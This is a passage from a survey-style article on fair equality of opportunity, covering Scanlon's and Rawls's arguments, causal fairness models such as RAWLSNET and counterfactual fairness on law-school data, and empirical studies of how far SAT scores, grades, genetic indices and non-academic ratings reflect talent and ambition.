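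For surgeons, the good reason is presumably that patients benefit from having skilled people in the posts. If the hospital hires the nephew, it can no longer give the rejected surgeon this reason for having less than the nephew. On this account, talent matters because of what talented people do in the job, not because it deserves a reward in itself. For the same reason, Scanlon thinks a position that requires no special skill might fairly be filled by lot.

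Scanlon is not sure that his argument covers every case. If a hospital has many equally good candidates and hires only friends of people in power, patients lose nothing, but the other candidates still seem to have a complaint. The argument also suggests that an employer needs to examine applications only as carefully as is worthwhile for the institution, but applicants may feel entitled to more. Scanlon thinks both cases may point to a separate right to fair treatment.

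Scanlon's account leaves a medical school considerable freedom in choosing students. If rural areas lack doctors, the school may prefer applicants who will work there. It may also favour members of a group that many people wrongly believe to be incapable of such work, because seeing them do it well can weaken the prejudice. Both policies count as selection on merit if they serve the school's proper purposes and the people selected have the skills to perform well. Scanlon adds that such considerations have limits when a school chooses people to train as brain surgeons.

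However, the argument for merit does not require anyone to help poor children become good candidates, because patients are well served if rich families produce enough good surgeons. Society might still want a larger pool of talent, but Scanlon distinguishes this from what it owes the children themselves. His third claim concerns that obligation and corresponds to the substantive half of Rawls's ideal.

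### Objections to fair equality of opportunity

Some egalitarians doubt that the ideal is worth achieving. Arneson objects that it has a "meritocratic bias", because it directs resources to talented people among the worst off instead of to the worst off in general. A government that pays for a gifted poor student to go to medical school may have less to spend on a classmate who struggles to read. Luck egalitarians regard the classmate's lack of talent as bad luck too.

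Scanlon replies that this misreads Rawls. He treats a place at medical school as a position of advantage, like a job, so giving it only to the talented is justified only if doing so benefits the worst off as a group, including those without talent. In his view, fair equality of opportunity is distinctive because it demands that all children have the upbringing and basic education they need to become good candidates if they have the talent. Most of the spending needed to meet this demand would also help the struggling reader. But the reply only partly answers Arneson, because fair equality still takes priority over the difference principle, so better prospects for talented poor children come before larger gains for less talented ones.

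Rawls justified this priority, in a passage that Scanlon quotes, by writing that people excluded from such positions lose not only money but also the self-realisation that comes from skilled work. The philosopher Cynthia Stark defends fair equality on behalf of disabled people. She argues that a luck-egalitarian society might give them equal opportunity for welfare yet largely prevent them from competing for desirable positions, which would lower their political and economic status. Her argument suggests that compensation cannot fully replace a fair chance at the positions.

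Scanlon's reading also implies that the remedy for unequal schooling should come before medical school admission rather than at that stage. Yet he requires all three parts of his answer to hold, so even a faultless admissions procedure does not justify the resulting inequality if poor children have had no fair chance to become good candidates.

The family limits any such remedy. Rawls admitted that society can achieve fair equality of opportunity only imperfectly as long as the family exists in some form, and *Dilemmas of Rawlsian Opportunity* (Gomberg, 2010) argues that working-class children have less opportunity even under Rawls's principle. Few philosophers conclude that society should abolish the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend bedtime stories because parents need to do such things to have a close relationship with their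 children. They do not extend this defence to expensive private schools or trust funds, which such a relationship hardly requires.

Scanlon describes the resulting dilemma, in which the state must either give every child what the richest families provide, which seems very difficult, or limit what parents may do, which he finds unacceptable. He looks for a way out by comparing schooling with lawsuits between rich and poor. A court can be fair to the poor party if the state pays for an equally effective lawyer or limits what the rich party can spend. It can also change its procedures so that expensive lawyers make less difference. A medical school could similarly ignore achievements that are easy to buy, such as unpaid work experience abroad.

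In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Arneson suggests spending far more on the education of poor children than on that of others. Wealthy parents would go on helping their own children, and the extra public money would roughly offset their efforts without the need to inspect homes. This would take years to affect who applies to medical school, and until then the school has to choose among applicants who grew up under the old arrangements.

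## Causal models and simulations that include talent as a variable

The surgeons example used invented chances for each stage and assumed that everyone was equally talented. A causal model is a more general version of the same exercise. The researcher lists the variables and specifies which affect which, and how. Talent can be one of the variables even if nobody has measured it, because the researcher can assume how common it is and what it does. The researcher can then ask, for example, how many poor students a college would have to admit for equally talented people to end up with equal chances of a good job.

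### Solving for fair admissions

Liu and colleagues wrote the program RAWLSNET to answer such questions. It works on Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Their main example has five variables with two values each. Talent and family status are independent of each other, and both affect test scores. Test scores and family status affect admission to college, and college and family status affect the chance of a good job.

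The user of RAWLSNET specifies which variables may justify unequal prospects (here talent), which may not (family status), which position counts as the advantage (the job) and which decision the program may change (college admission). RAWLSNET keeps all other probabilities fixed and searches for admission probabilities that make the job independent of family status among people with the same talent. This is the condition for fair equality of opportunity when ambition is left out. Liu and colleagues include ambition when they state the ideal, but none of their networks has a variable for it.

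Let *c* be the chance of admission for someone with family status *s* and test result *e*. Let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the chances of a good job with and without college, which also depend on family status. Then

$$P(\text{job} \mid t, s) = \sum_e P(e \mid t, s)\,\big[c_{s,e}\,h_{1,s} + (1-c_{s,e})\,h_{0,s}\big].$$

The only unknowns are the admission chances, and the formula never multiplies one by another. Setting the results for poor and well-off people equal therefore gives one linear equation for each level of talent. That makes two equations with four unknowns, so Liu and colleagues hold the admission chances of well-off applicants fixed and solve for those of poor applicants.

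Some invented numbers show what this can involve.

| | Well-off | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test, if talented | 80% | 60% |
| Passes the test, if not talented | 40% | 20% |
| Gets a good job with college | 70% | 60% |
| Gets a good job without college | 30% | 20% |

Suppose the college admits 55% of applicants who pass the test and 5% of those who fail, whatever their background. A talented person then has a 48% chance of a good job if well-off and 34% if poor. For less talented people, the chances are 40% and 26%. To close both gaps without changing anything for the well-off, the college must admit 90% of the poor applicants who pass and 40% of those who fail.

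These rates are so high because the college has to make up for what happens after graduation as well as for bad schools. A poor graduate still has a 60% chance of a good job, compared with 70% for a well-off graduate. If employers prefer people from wealthy families, they still violate formal equality even though the condition for fair equality now holds. Changing admissions neither adds nor removes violations of formal equality in hiring. The rates are also based on the assumption that college helps people who failed the test as much as people who passed it, since the test has no further effect in the network once someone is admitted. If many of the newly admitted students dropped out, the calculated rates would be too low.

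The solution also requires more places. If the two groups are equally large and half of each is talented, the share of applicants admitted rises from 30% to 47.5%. With places for only 40%, the college could still equalise job prospects, but only by cutting the admission rate of the well-off from 35% to 27.5%. When Liu and colleagues capped admissions at 50% in their own example, there was no exact solution, but the program found the closest approximation, which left a much smaller gap than before.

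Their example of political campaigns has no exact solution even without a cap. Leadership skill represents talent, coming from a political family is the unfair advantage, and the decision to be changed is who gets campaign funding. At first, good leaders have a 74.1% chance of election if they come from a political family and 42.3% if they do not. An exact solution would require seven of the eight funding probabilities to be above 1. The closest possible solution gives good leaders chances of 68.2% and 62.6%, respectively. However, unless nearly four fifths of candidates come from political families, this solution elects a larger share of candidates than before, which is impossible if the number of seats is fixed.

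### Real data without a measure of talent

Liu and colleagues also applied RAWLSNET to records of students in India who were looking for their first jobs. They aimed to give men and women of equal talent the same chance of a salary above the median by changing who gets an internship. They measured talent by the earliest standardised school score in the data, divided into high and low at the median.

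| School score | Men, before | Women, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.86% | 30.59% | 43.06% |
| High | 61.87% | 33.89% | 47.76% |

The last column contains predictions, since nobody reassigned any internships. The predictions depend on internships leading to better jobs. Students who get internships may also differ in other ways that employers value, in which case giving the internships to other students would have less effect.

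The school score is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy, because home life affects even early tests, and "the very bias we are attempting to eliminate may creep into the proxy". Suppose 80% of talented pupils in one group get a high score, but only 40% in another. Suppose also that RAWLSNET gives all high scorers a 60% chance of a good salary and all low scorers a 20% chance. The program would report that it had achieved fair equality, but talented people would have a 52% chance of a good salary in the first group and a 36% chance in the second.

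For staff promotions, Liu and colleagues used a synthetic data set made by IBM, with level of education as the proxy for talent. Education is itself a qualification, so this choice assumes much of what is in question. If a company's women had been kept out of university, comparing men and women with the same degree would not reveal it. The results show that the condition can be met by making both men and women worse off. Among employees with doctorates, 40.19% of men and 36.51% of women had the better promotion record before the adjustment, and 34.80% of both did afterwards.

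A network adjusted by RAWLSNET can also generate "aspirational data", artificial records from a society in which the condition holds. This use depends less on measuring talent. If an algorithm trained on such records still treats groups unfairly, biased data cannot be the only cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers who are unsure which network is right should test the same policy in several. A policy that works in all of them is a safer choice than one that fails badly in some.

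### Inferring "knowledge" from law-school records

Kusner and colleagues tried to infer the hidden variable instead of choosing a recorded score to represent it. Their survey data covered 21,790 students at 163 American law schools and included each student's race, sex, college grades (GPA), law-school entrance exam (LSAT) score and first-year grades. They aimed to predict first-year grades in a counterfactually fair way, meaning that the prediction would be the same had the student been of another race or sex.

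They believed that race and sex had biased all three measures of performance, so no recorded score was safe to use. Their model therefore includes an unrecorded variable *K*, which they call knowledge. The equation for college grades, with *R* for race and *S* for sex, is

$$\text{GPA} = b + w_K K + w_R R + w_S S + \text{noise},$$

and the equations for the entrance exam and first-year grades are similar. By assumption, *K* has the same distribution for every race and both sexes. A program works backwards from a student's scores, race and sex to the likely values of *K*, and then predicts first-year grades from *K* alone. A second fair model skips *K*. It subtracts from each score the part that race and sex predict, and uses what is left.

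| Model | Information used for the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, by subtraction | What is left of GPA and LSAT after subtraction | 0.918 |
| Fair, by inference | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The largest error is about 6% greater than the smallest, so fairness seems to reduce accuracy only slightly here. But the errors measure how well each model predicts first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues themselves consider biased, so a model that reproduces the bias is counted as more accurate. Their test of fairness is also limited, because it assumes that the model with *K* is true without checking it. They used that model to simulate the same students with a different race or sex, then checked whether the predictions changed. Changing race shifted the predictions of the full model and, to a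 lesser extent, those of the unaware one. Changing sex made almost no difference, because the estimated effects of sex on the scores were very small.

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS questioned whether such a complex method was necessary, and suggested removing race and sex from the scores and taking the main component of what remains. The reviewer thought the method was already close to this. If so, it resembles Roemer's ranking within groups and depends on the same assumption, that talent has the same distribution in each group. That assumption is doubtful here because the survey covers only people whom law schools had already admitted.

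It is also not clear that *K* represents talent. Its name suggests developed ability, but the assumption of equal distribution fits innate potential better. *K* also includes everything other than race and sex that affects performance in general. The model has no variable for family income, so if a white student from a poor family had worse teachers than an equally talented white student from a rich family, the model will estimate a lower *K* for the poorer student. Its predictions could therefore be counterfactually fair with respect to race and sex but still violate fair equality with respect to social class.

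### Why the data do not settle which model is right

Suppose the average exam score of one group is 10 points lower than that of another. Let *γ* be the part of the gap that reflects a real difference in knowledge, and *δ* the part by which the exam understates what the lower-scoring group knows. The scores reveal only that

$$\gamma + \delta = 10.$$

Kusner and colleagues' model sets *γ* to 0, but a model that sets *δ* to 0 can fit the scores equally well. Someone who wants to select on present knowledge would add 10 points to the lower group's scores under the first model and nothing under the second. Someone who wants to select on talent, and believes that it is equally distributed among the applicants, would add 10 points under either model, though no record of scores can show that this belief is true.

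More data would help with some of these questions but not all. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even after experiments on every variable. If a school randomly offers tutoring and 60% of the tutored students pass an exam, compared with 50% of the others, tutoring may have helped 10% of students and harmed none, or helped 30% and harmed 20%. The experiment establishes the average effect, but counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to each individual. Kusner and colleagues therefore regard such models as provisional conjectures.

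Later work on the same survey has improved the methods but not removed this dependence. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) compared predictions for Black and white students. Predicting from inferred knowledge alone gave an error of 1.086. The paper's method reduced this to 1.054 and left very little unfairness by the paper's own measure. However, its guarantee holds only if the causal model is valid. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) interpreted the counterfactual question differently and found that this can change which prediction models count as fair.

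### Whether fair selection stays fair

The law-school model treats knowledge as fixed, but people respond to decisions about them. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) uses the same causal model but lets students change their knowledge in response to the prediction, so a designer has to consider fairness both before and after students respond. Repeated decisions raise the same issue on a larger scale. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), research on hiring, lending and education has found that fairness constraints can help the groups they are meant to protect, harm them or make no difference, depending on how people and institutions react. Because equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can both widen later gaps between groups, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proposes instead limiting the gap between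 the groups' average scores after the decision.

Most such models start with groups that already differ, but in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a gap could arise between groups that start out identical. In their model, two equal-sized groups compete for college places in every generation. Each person is either a "high type" or a "low type", and the college identifies the types perfectly. It admits high types first, fills every place, and gives people of the same type the same chance regardless of group. This policy satisfies equalised odds. Pokharel and colleagues prove that only one non-random way of dividing the places between the groups meets all these requirements.

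College then changes people. A share *p* of those admitted are high types in the next generation. High types who miss out keep their status with a much smaller probability, and low types who miss out remain low. Once there are enough places for all the high types, plus a share *r* of the low types, the gap between the groups follows a simple rule:

$$\text{next gap} = p\,(1-r) \times \text{present gap}.$$

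Since *p* is less than 1, the gap shrinks, and on average the groups return to parity. The more reliably college confers success, the longer this takes. With places for 30% of the population, a gap takes roughly five generations to halve if *p* is 0.9, and nearly fifty if *p* is 0.99.

Chance also keeps creating new gaps, especially in small groups. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 100 generations with places for only 10% of the population. With 10 people in each group, nearly all the high types typically belonged to one group at some point. With 100 people in each, the largest gap was still about half as big. This kind of luck matters little for university admissions across a whole country, but it could matter for promotions in a small firm.

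The outcome changes if success helps other members of one's group. In a second version of the model, people in the leading group who miss out on college get a bonus to their chance of becoming high types, perhaps because they know successful people who can recommend them for jobs. A small bonus is enough to make the gap permanent, even though the college's decisions satisfy equalised odds throughout. With the same 30% of places and *p* = 0.9, and assuming that high types who miss out always lose their status, a bonus of 3 percentage points means that about 35% of the leading group and 20% of the other end up as high types. A bonus of 15 points or more shuts the trailing group out of college.

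Pokharel and colleagues ran simulations with a continuous scale of ability and 500 people in each group to check that the result did not depend on having only two types. Without a bonus, each group ended up with about half the places. An average bonus of 0.06 initial standard deviations of ability gave the leading group about 60%. Larger colleges reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

Parity between groups also does not guarantee fair equality of opportunity. Children in the two-type model inherit their parents' type, including any improvement that college produced, so a type is more like a family's accumulated advantage than innate talent. In the first version, with college places for 30% of children and *p* = 0.9, both groups settle at 27% high types. Every child of a high-type parent then goes to college, compared with about 4% of the children of low-type parents. A Rawlsian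 who counts parents' success as part of social background would hardly call this equal opportunity. The model also leaves out things that might weaken the inheritance of advantage, such as low types who succeed without college.

### Effort that depends on the expected reward

A gap can even appear in the first round of selection. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models two groups of candidates who have the same distribution of ability and take the same exam, which measures merit perfectly. The groups differ only in how much their members expect to gain from a place. Members of the disadvantaged group expect a fraction *ρ* of what the others expect, for example because they believe that employers will pay them less. Each candidate decides how hard to work by comparing the expected reward with the effort.

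In a large population, this leads to a threshold *t*. Candidates who value a place at *t* or more do just enough work to get in, and the rest do none. In the simplest version everyone has the same ability, and the value of a place varies evenly between 0 and 1 in the advantaged group and between 0 and *ρ* in the other. If *α* is the disadvantaged group's share of all candidates and *c* the share of candidates selected, the threshold has to satisfy

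$$(1-\alpha)(1-t) + \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{\rho}\right) = c,$$

as long as some members of both groups compete. Suppose the groups are equally large and there are places for one candidate in ten. If the disadvantaged group expects 10% less from a place, 14.7% of the advantaged group and 5.3% of the disadvantaged group get in. If it expects 20% less, nobody from that group gets in at all. To meet the four-fifths rule, the difference in expectations could be no more than about 2.4%.

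Formal equality holds here because the best candidates win. Fair equality also holds if we count candidates' ambition at the time of the exam, but not if we count the ambition that rejected candidates would have had with equal prospects. The lower expectations may also be accurate. Celis and colleagues cite figures showing that the median American woman earned 83.1% of what the median man did in 2021. If candidates expect unequal pay because pay is unequal, the remedy lies with employers, not the exam. But the institution can still affect effort. In the model, selecting the same share of each group lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group, whose members then work harder on average.

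Celis and colleagues applied the model to the 2024 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, in which 28.9% of the men and 19.4% of the women qualified. From these figures they calculated that *ρ* was about 0.88, meaning that women valued success at about 88% of what men did. They assumed that expectations explained the entire gap and worked out how large the difference in expectations would have to be, without asking any candidates what they expected. They acknowledge that *ρ* is difficult to measure in practice. A calculation like this can show that lower expectations would be enough to produce the gap, but not that they did produce it.

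Suppose instead that women value a place as much as men do, but need about 13% more effort to reach the same score, perhaps because fewer of them have had good coaching. A woman will then compete only if she values a place at *t*/0.88 or more. The equation for the threshold is unchanged, so the model predicts the same results as before for both sexes. But better coaching would now close the gap, while better career prospects would not address its cause. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence about the candidates, such as how long they studied, who taught them and what they hoped to earn.

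## Measurement studies: how far tests, grades and other data reflect talent and ambition

No record shows how talented people are, so it is hard to check whether a proxy is clean, meaning that equally talented and ambitious people produce the same spread of values whatever their background. Because a direct check would require comparing people already known to be equally talented, researchers use indirect methods. Some compare the average scores of two groups and assume that the groups are equally talented. Others follow people for several years to see whether those with equal scores go on to do equally well, or look at whether scores change when people's circumstances change.

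### Admission tests and family income

Scores on the SAT and the ACT, the standard admission tests for American colleges, rise steeply with family income. In the Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT/ACT test scores* (2023), the economist David Deming said that about 17% of test takers from the richest fifth of families scored 1300 or higher (out of 1600 on the SAT), compared with about 2.5% from the poorest fifth. Only about a quarter of children from the poorest fifth took either test, while at least 80% of children from high-income families did.

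Unequal talent, unequal upbringing and a flaw in the tests could each produce such a gap. Deming attributes it to unequal opportunities that build up over 18 years. If talent is equally common in rich and poor families, test scores must reflect something besides talent. The distortion is probably larger than it appears among test takers, because the few poor children who take a test are likely to be more talented, on average, than those who do not.

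For formal equality of opportunity, what matters is whether the tests misjudge what students can do by the time they sit them. Researchers cannot tell this from the gap, so they look at what happens to students later.

### What tests and school grades predict

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, studied 14,620 students at several Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Among students from similar racial and social backgrounds, those with a perfect SAT score had first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those with a score of 1200. A comparable difference in high school grades, 4.0 versus 3.2, was associated with a difference of less than 0.1 points in first-year grades. On their own, test scores accounted for 19% of the variation in first-year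 grades, and high school grades for about 5%.

The tests also predict success after college. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, linked admissions records to tax data and adjusted for the advantages of attending a better college. Among Ivy-Plus applicants of the same race, sex and parental income, those with higher test scores were more likely to reach the top 1% of earners, attend an elite graduate school or work for a prestigious firm. School grades predicted almost nothing except among applicants from the same school, perhaps because schools grade differently.

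These results come from an unusual group of students. Elaine Allensworth, who co-wrote a 2020 study of pupils in Chicago's public schools, told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that grades were stronger and more consistent predictors of college graduation than ACT scores. Her study covered pupils before colleges had selected among them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grades are less informative at the top because so many applicants have grades near the maximum of 4.0. They add that grades partly record attendance, which may matter more for finishing a degree than for doing well at an elite college.

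The University of California, selective but much larger, falls in between. According to the university's summary of a 2020 task-force report, test scores had recently come to predict first-year grades better than school grades did. But even the best conventional proxies are fairly weak when judged by how much variation they explain. Tests and grades together explained no more than 26% of the variation in how students did, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

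Studies also disagree on whether the tests predict grades equally well for all students. The California task force found that test scores explained more of the variation in grades among low-income and first-generation students (those whose parents did not go to college) than among other students. A national study by Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, suggests the opposite. The correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades was 0.53 for students with a parent who had a graduate degree, and 0.47 for students whose parents had not finished high school. This matters because equally talented people can have unequal chances if scores are noisier for some groups than for others.

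### Whether the SAT underestimates disadvantaged students

Arif Khan and colleagues state that the SAT systematically over-predicts the later performance of privileged students and under-predicts that of less privileged ones, because some can afford much more preparation than others. In support, they reproduce a chart of SAT mathematics scores by race, but it shows only that average scores differ between groups, not that students from different groups with the same score perform differently later.

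Researchers test such claims by studying differential prediction. They fit one equation that predicts college grades from test scores for all students together, and then calculate the average error for each group. With *Y* for a student's actual grades, *Ŷ(S)* for the grades predicted from score *S*, and *A* for background, the average error is

$$e_a = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y - \hat Y(S) \mid A=a\,].$$

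If *e*ₐ is positive, members of the group do better at college than their scores predict, so the test underestimates them. In a study from the College Board, which owns the SAT, Marini and colleagues calculated these errors for 223,858 students at 171 colleges. The table gives the errors in points on the four-point grade scale.

| Highest education of parents | Error when predicting from the SAT | Error when predicting from school grades |
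|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| High school diploma | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Associate degree (two years of college) | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Bachelor's degree | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Graduate degree | +0.03 | +0.09 |

The errors are small, but their direction is the opposite of what Arif Khan and colleagues describe. Students with less educated parents did slightly worse at college than their SAT scores predicted, and predictions from school grades had larger errors. The SAT did underestimate women's college grades by 0.12 points and overestimate men's by 0.16. For students whose best language was not English, the reading and writing section under-predicted grades by 0.13 points and the mathematics section over-predicted them by 0.11. The reading and writing section presumably measures in part how well these students know English.

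Friedman and colleagues found much the same at Ivy-Plus colleges. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, first-generation students had grades 0.07 points lower than others, and students from low-income families had grades 0.04 points lower. Students from less advantaged high schools did about as well as their classmates. Each comparison holds the other recorded characteristics fixed, so the gap may be larger for a student with several disadvantages.

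These results are awkward for the formal-plus contest, which gives bonus points to people whose later performance a test underestimates. By the College Board's figures, the bonus should go to women. If the contest corrected errors in both directions, it would also deduct points from first-generation students, whose performance the test overestimates. At Ivy-Plus colleges, an SAT score 100 points higher went with a GPA about 0.1 points higher, so the deduction would be 60 or 70 SAT points.

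However, over-prediction does not show that a test favours a group. Suppose a test measures students' preparation with some random noise, which is the same for everybody. Let *Q* be a student's preparation, expressed on the same scale as the score, *μ*ₐ the average preparation in group *a*, and *ρ* the test's reliability (the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences). In the standard statistical model, the average preparation of students in group *a* with score *s* is

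$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Q \mid S=s, A=a\,] = \rho\,s + (1-\rho)\,\mu_a.$$

If the test's reliability is 0.9 and the two groups average 600 and 500, students who score 600 have an average preparation of 600 in the first group and 590 in the second. More of the second group's high scores are due to luck, because fewer of its members are that well prepared. The test therefore over-predicts for the second group, even though two equally prepared students always have the same chance of any given score. Deducting ten points from everyone in that group would remove this error at 600 but give equally prepared students unequal chances, which is again the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Fishkin's bonus for under-prediction therefore seems closer to calibration than to equalised odds, the criterion with which Arif Khan and colleagues identify it.

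Selection can also distort the results, because only admitted students have college grades. Suppose a college admits first-generation applicants who score 1400 if the rest of their application is good, but other applicants with that score only if the rest is outstanding. The first-generation students will then tend to get lower grades than classmates with the same score, even if the test treated all applicants alike. Marini and colleagues list affirmative action among the possible explanations for their results, along with early schooling, adjustment to college life and differences in course choices. The pattern may also depend on the college. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, compared predictions by sex and ethnicity across hundreds of student samples and found that different groups benefited at different colleges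 and on different parts of the test.

In England, the evidence on school exams is closer to what Arif Khan and colleagues claim about the SAT. Researchers at Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, found that private school students were less likely to get a good degree than comprehensive school students with similar prior results. NCSEHE's *State school kids do better at uni* puts the difference at about seven percentage points among students with the same A-level results. It also cites an Australian study in which state school students did as well in their first year as private school students with entrance scores three to six points higher.

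The English difference seems to disappear among the strongest students. Times Higher Education reports that it was not significant among those with the highest A-level grades, and according to Tes, a study at the University of Cambridge found no difference between students from state and private schools. Whether a score underestimates disadvantaged students therefore seems to depend on the exam, the kind of disadvantage and how selective the university is. The best evidence suggests that the SAT does not generally underestimate the later grades of students from poor or less educated families.

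### Why accurate prediction does not make a proxy clean

Differential prediction compares one product of a person's upbringing with another. Ignoring noise, and putting everything on the same scale, let *T* be a student's talent, *d*₁ what disadvantage has cost them in ability by the time of the test, and *m* the amount by which the test understates that ability. Let *d*₂ be the cost of disadvantage by the time they receive their college grades. Then the score is *S* = *T* − *d*₁ − *m*, the later performance is *Y* = *T* − *d*₂, and the difference is

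$$Y - S = d_1 + m - d_2.$$

Talent cancels out of the comparison, so the study can show whether the total disadvantage has grown or shrunk since the test, but not how large it was at the time.

For example, two students might both have a talent of 8. One grew up with every advantage, scores 8 on a test and performs at 8 in college. Poor schooling has set the other back 2 points, and the test measures this loss accurately, so she scores 6. If she also performs at 6 in college, the test has predicted both students' performance perfectly, but it understates her talent by 2 points. If good teaching lets her make up half the loss, she performs at 7 and the test appears to underestimate her. If she has to work nights and performs at 5, it appears to overestimate her.

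Unbiased prediction does not even guarantee that a test measures present ability fairly. If the second student's ability is 6 but she scores only 5 because she could not afford coaching, and night work then lowers her performance to 5, her score matches her performance and the test looks unbiased. Friedman and colleagues reason that a student whom the test underestimated would outperform others once colleges judged everyone without that bias. This holds only if students face similar conditions at college. The English results are equally ambiguous. Students from state schools may catch up because university narrows the gap in teaching, because coaching had inflated private pupils' grades, or, as Cambridge Assessment notes, because private pupils have less reason to work hard at university.

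Rigdon, Kostal and colleagues found in *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT–Freshman Grade Relationships* that controlling for parents' education and income barely weakens the link between test scores and college grades. This is good evidence that the SAT measures more than wealth. But a score of *T* − *d* also predicts well among people with the same *d*, so the finding does not show that background has no effect on the score.

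None of these authors claims that the tests measure innate talent. Friedman and colleagues call them measures of academic preparation, and Chetty and colleagues note that rich children may have access to coaching and other resources that raise their scores. *A Validation Review of the SAT and ACT* (2025) found the tests technically strong, but considers the validity of the decisions colleges base on them doubtful for disadvantaged students. The evidence on prediction is reassuring for a college that wants the best-prepared applicants, but a college that wants equally talented people to have equal chances would need to know *d*₁ + *m*, which these studies cannot measure.

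### Scores from early childhood

Liu and colleagues used the earliest school score in their Indian data to represent talent, reasoning that disadvantage accumulates and so affects earlier scores less. However, the gap between rich and poor children opens before school begins. Deming mentions differences in vocabulary, health and the ability to sit still on the first day of kindergarten. He believes that inequality then grows, mainly because of what children do outside school. Reardon (2014) cites research that found a large gap at the start of kindergarten and little change afterwards. On that view, disadvantage affects scores at age five almost as much as it affects later scores.

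Reardon also provides evidence that much of the gap is not innate. A given difference in family income now corresponds to a 30% to 60% larger difference in achievement than it did for American children born in the 1970s. The innate talents of rich and poor children can hardly have diverged so quickly. Reardon thinks the gap may have grown partly because parents now invest more in their children's cognitive development.

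Early test scores only partly predict what people later achieve. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records to tax records and, for children in New York City, to school test scores. Children of parents in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Mathematics scores in third grade, at about age eight, predicted well who would become an inventor but accounted for only about a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

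Talent may explain more or less than a third of the gap, with environment explaining the rest. Upbringing has already affected the scores of eight-year-olds, which would make talent's share smaller. But a single mathematics test is a noisy measure and may miss much of what makes an inventor, which could make talent's share larger.

Bell and colleagues have stronger evidence that environment matters. Children who grew up among inventors in a particular technology field were more likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors in the field included more women, but male inventors had no such effect on them. A general talent for invention could not easily explain patterns this specific.

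College completion shows a similar waste of early promise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Economic mobility and education* reports that 74.1% of high-scoring eighth-graders from the top quarter of families by social status completed college, compared with 28.8% of high scorers from the bottom quarter. The rate for low scorers from the top quarter was 30.3%, slightly higher than for high scorers from the bottom quarter. If poor children need more talent to reach the same score by age thirteen or fourteen, these figures understate the gap in prospects between equally talented rich and poor children.

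### Genetic indices

A child's genes do not change when the family hires a tutor, so a genetic measure might seem an ideal proxy for talent. Researchers build such indices by comparing the genomes of very large numbers of people and estimating how strongly each variant goes with years of schooling. A person's index is then a weighted sum,

$$G_i = \sum_j w_j\,x_{ij},$$

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant *j* that person *i* carries, and *w*ⱼ is the estimated weight of that variant.

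Papageorge and Thom (2020), in *Genes, Education, and Labor Market Outcomes*, applied an index of this kind to older Americans of European descent. In the top quarter of the index, about 63% of people with high-income fathers had graduated from college, compared with about 24% of those with low-income fathers. In the bottom quarter, about 27% of people with high-income fathers had graduated, slightly more than the share of people with low-income fathers in the top quarter.

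This pattern suggests that much potential went undeveloped, but the index measures that potential imperfectly. Parents pass on their genes, which also affect the home they provide, so part of the index's predictive power comes from upbringing. Siblings inherit different variants from the same parents by chance, so comparing them removes most of this problem. In these comparisons, indices for schooling predict only about half as well.

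The weights also depend on the society that produced the data. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that bars red-haired children from school. Genes for red hair would predict poor reading there, even though they don't affect the ability to learn. An employer there that used a genetic index to select for talent would reproduce the discrimination and make it seem biologically justified.

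Most of the underlying data come from people of European ancestry, and the indices also predict much less well for people of African ancestry. Differences in average index between such populations are not evidence of differences in talent. Even among people of European ancestry, an index explains only around a tenth of the variation in schooling. Researchers can use it to study large groups, but it is far too weak to rank individual applicants, and using it in a mixed population would treat applicants of different ancestry unequally.

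### Measures of ambition

Colleges have no test of ambition, so they look for signs of it in essays, extracurricular activities and leadership positions. At the Ivy-Plus colleges that Chetty and colleagues studied, admissions officers summarise this evidence in a non-academic rating. Applicants from the richest families receive much higher ratings than middle-class applicants with the same test scores, and much of the difference is related to the high schools they attended. Applicants from private high schools have far better non-academic ratings than those from public schools, but no better academic ratings.

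The non-academic ratings are also weak predictors of career success. Chetty and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the college attended, applicants with high non-academic ratings were no more likely than others to reach the top 1% of earners, attend an elite graduate school or work for a prestigious firm. By contrast, a high academic rating raised the chance of working for a prestigious firm by 7.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 22.4%. Colleges may have other reasons to value non-academic achievements, such as what these students contribute to campus life.

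School grades may be a better record of sustained effort, since they reward attendance and homework over several years. However, the same effort earns different grades at different schools. The California task force found that grade inflation was most pronounced at wealthy high schools, according to Local News Matters (2020). The decision to apply is also an imperfect measure of ambition. Among students with the same test scores, those from the richest 1% of families were 62% more likely than middle-class students to apply to selective state universities. Money surely explains some of this gap, particularly for students who would have to pay higher out-of-state fees.

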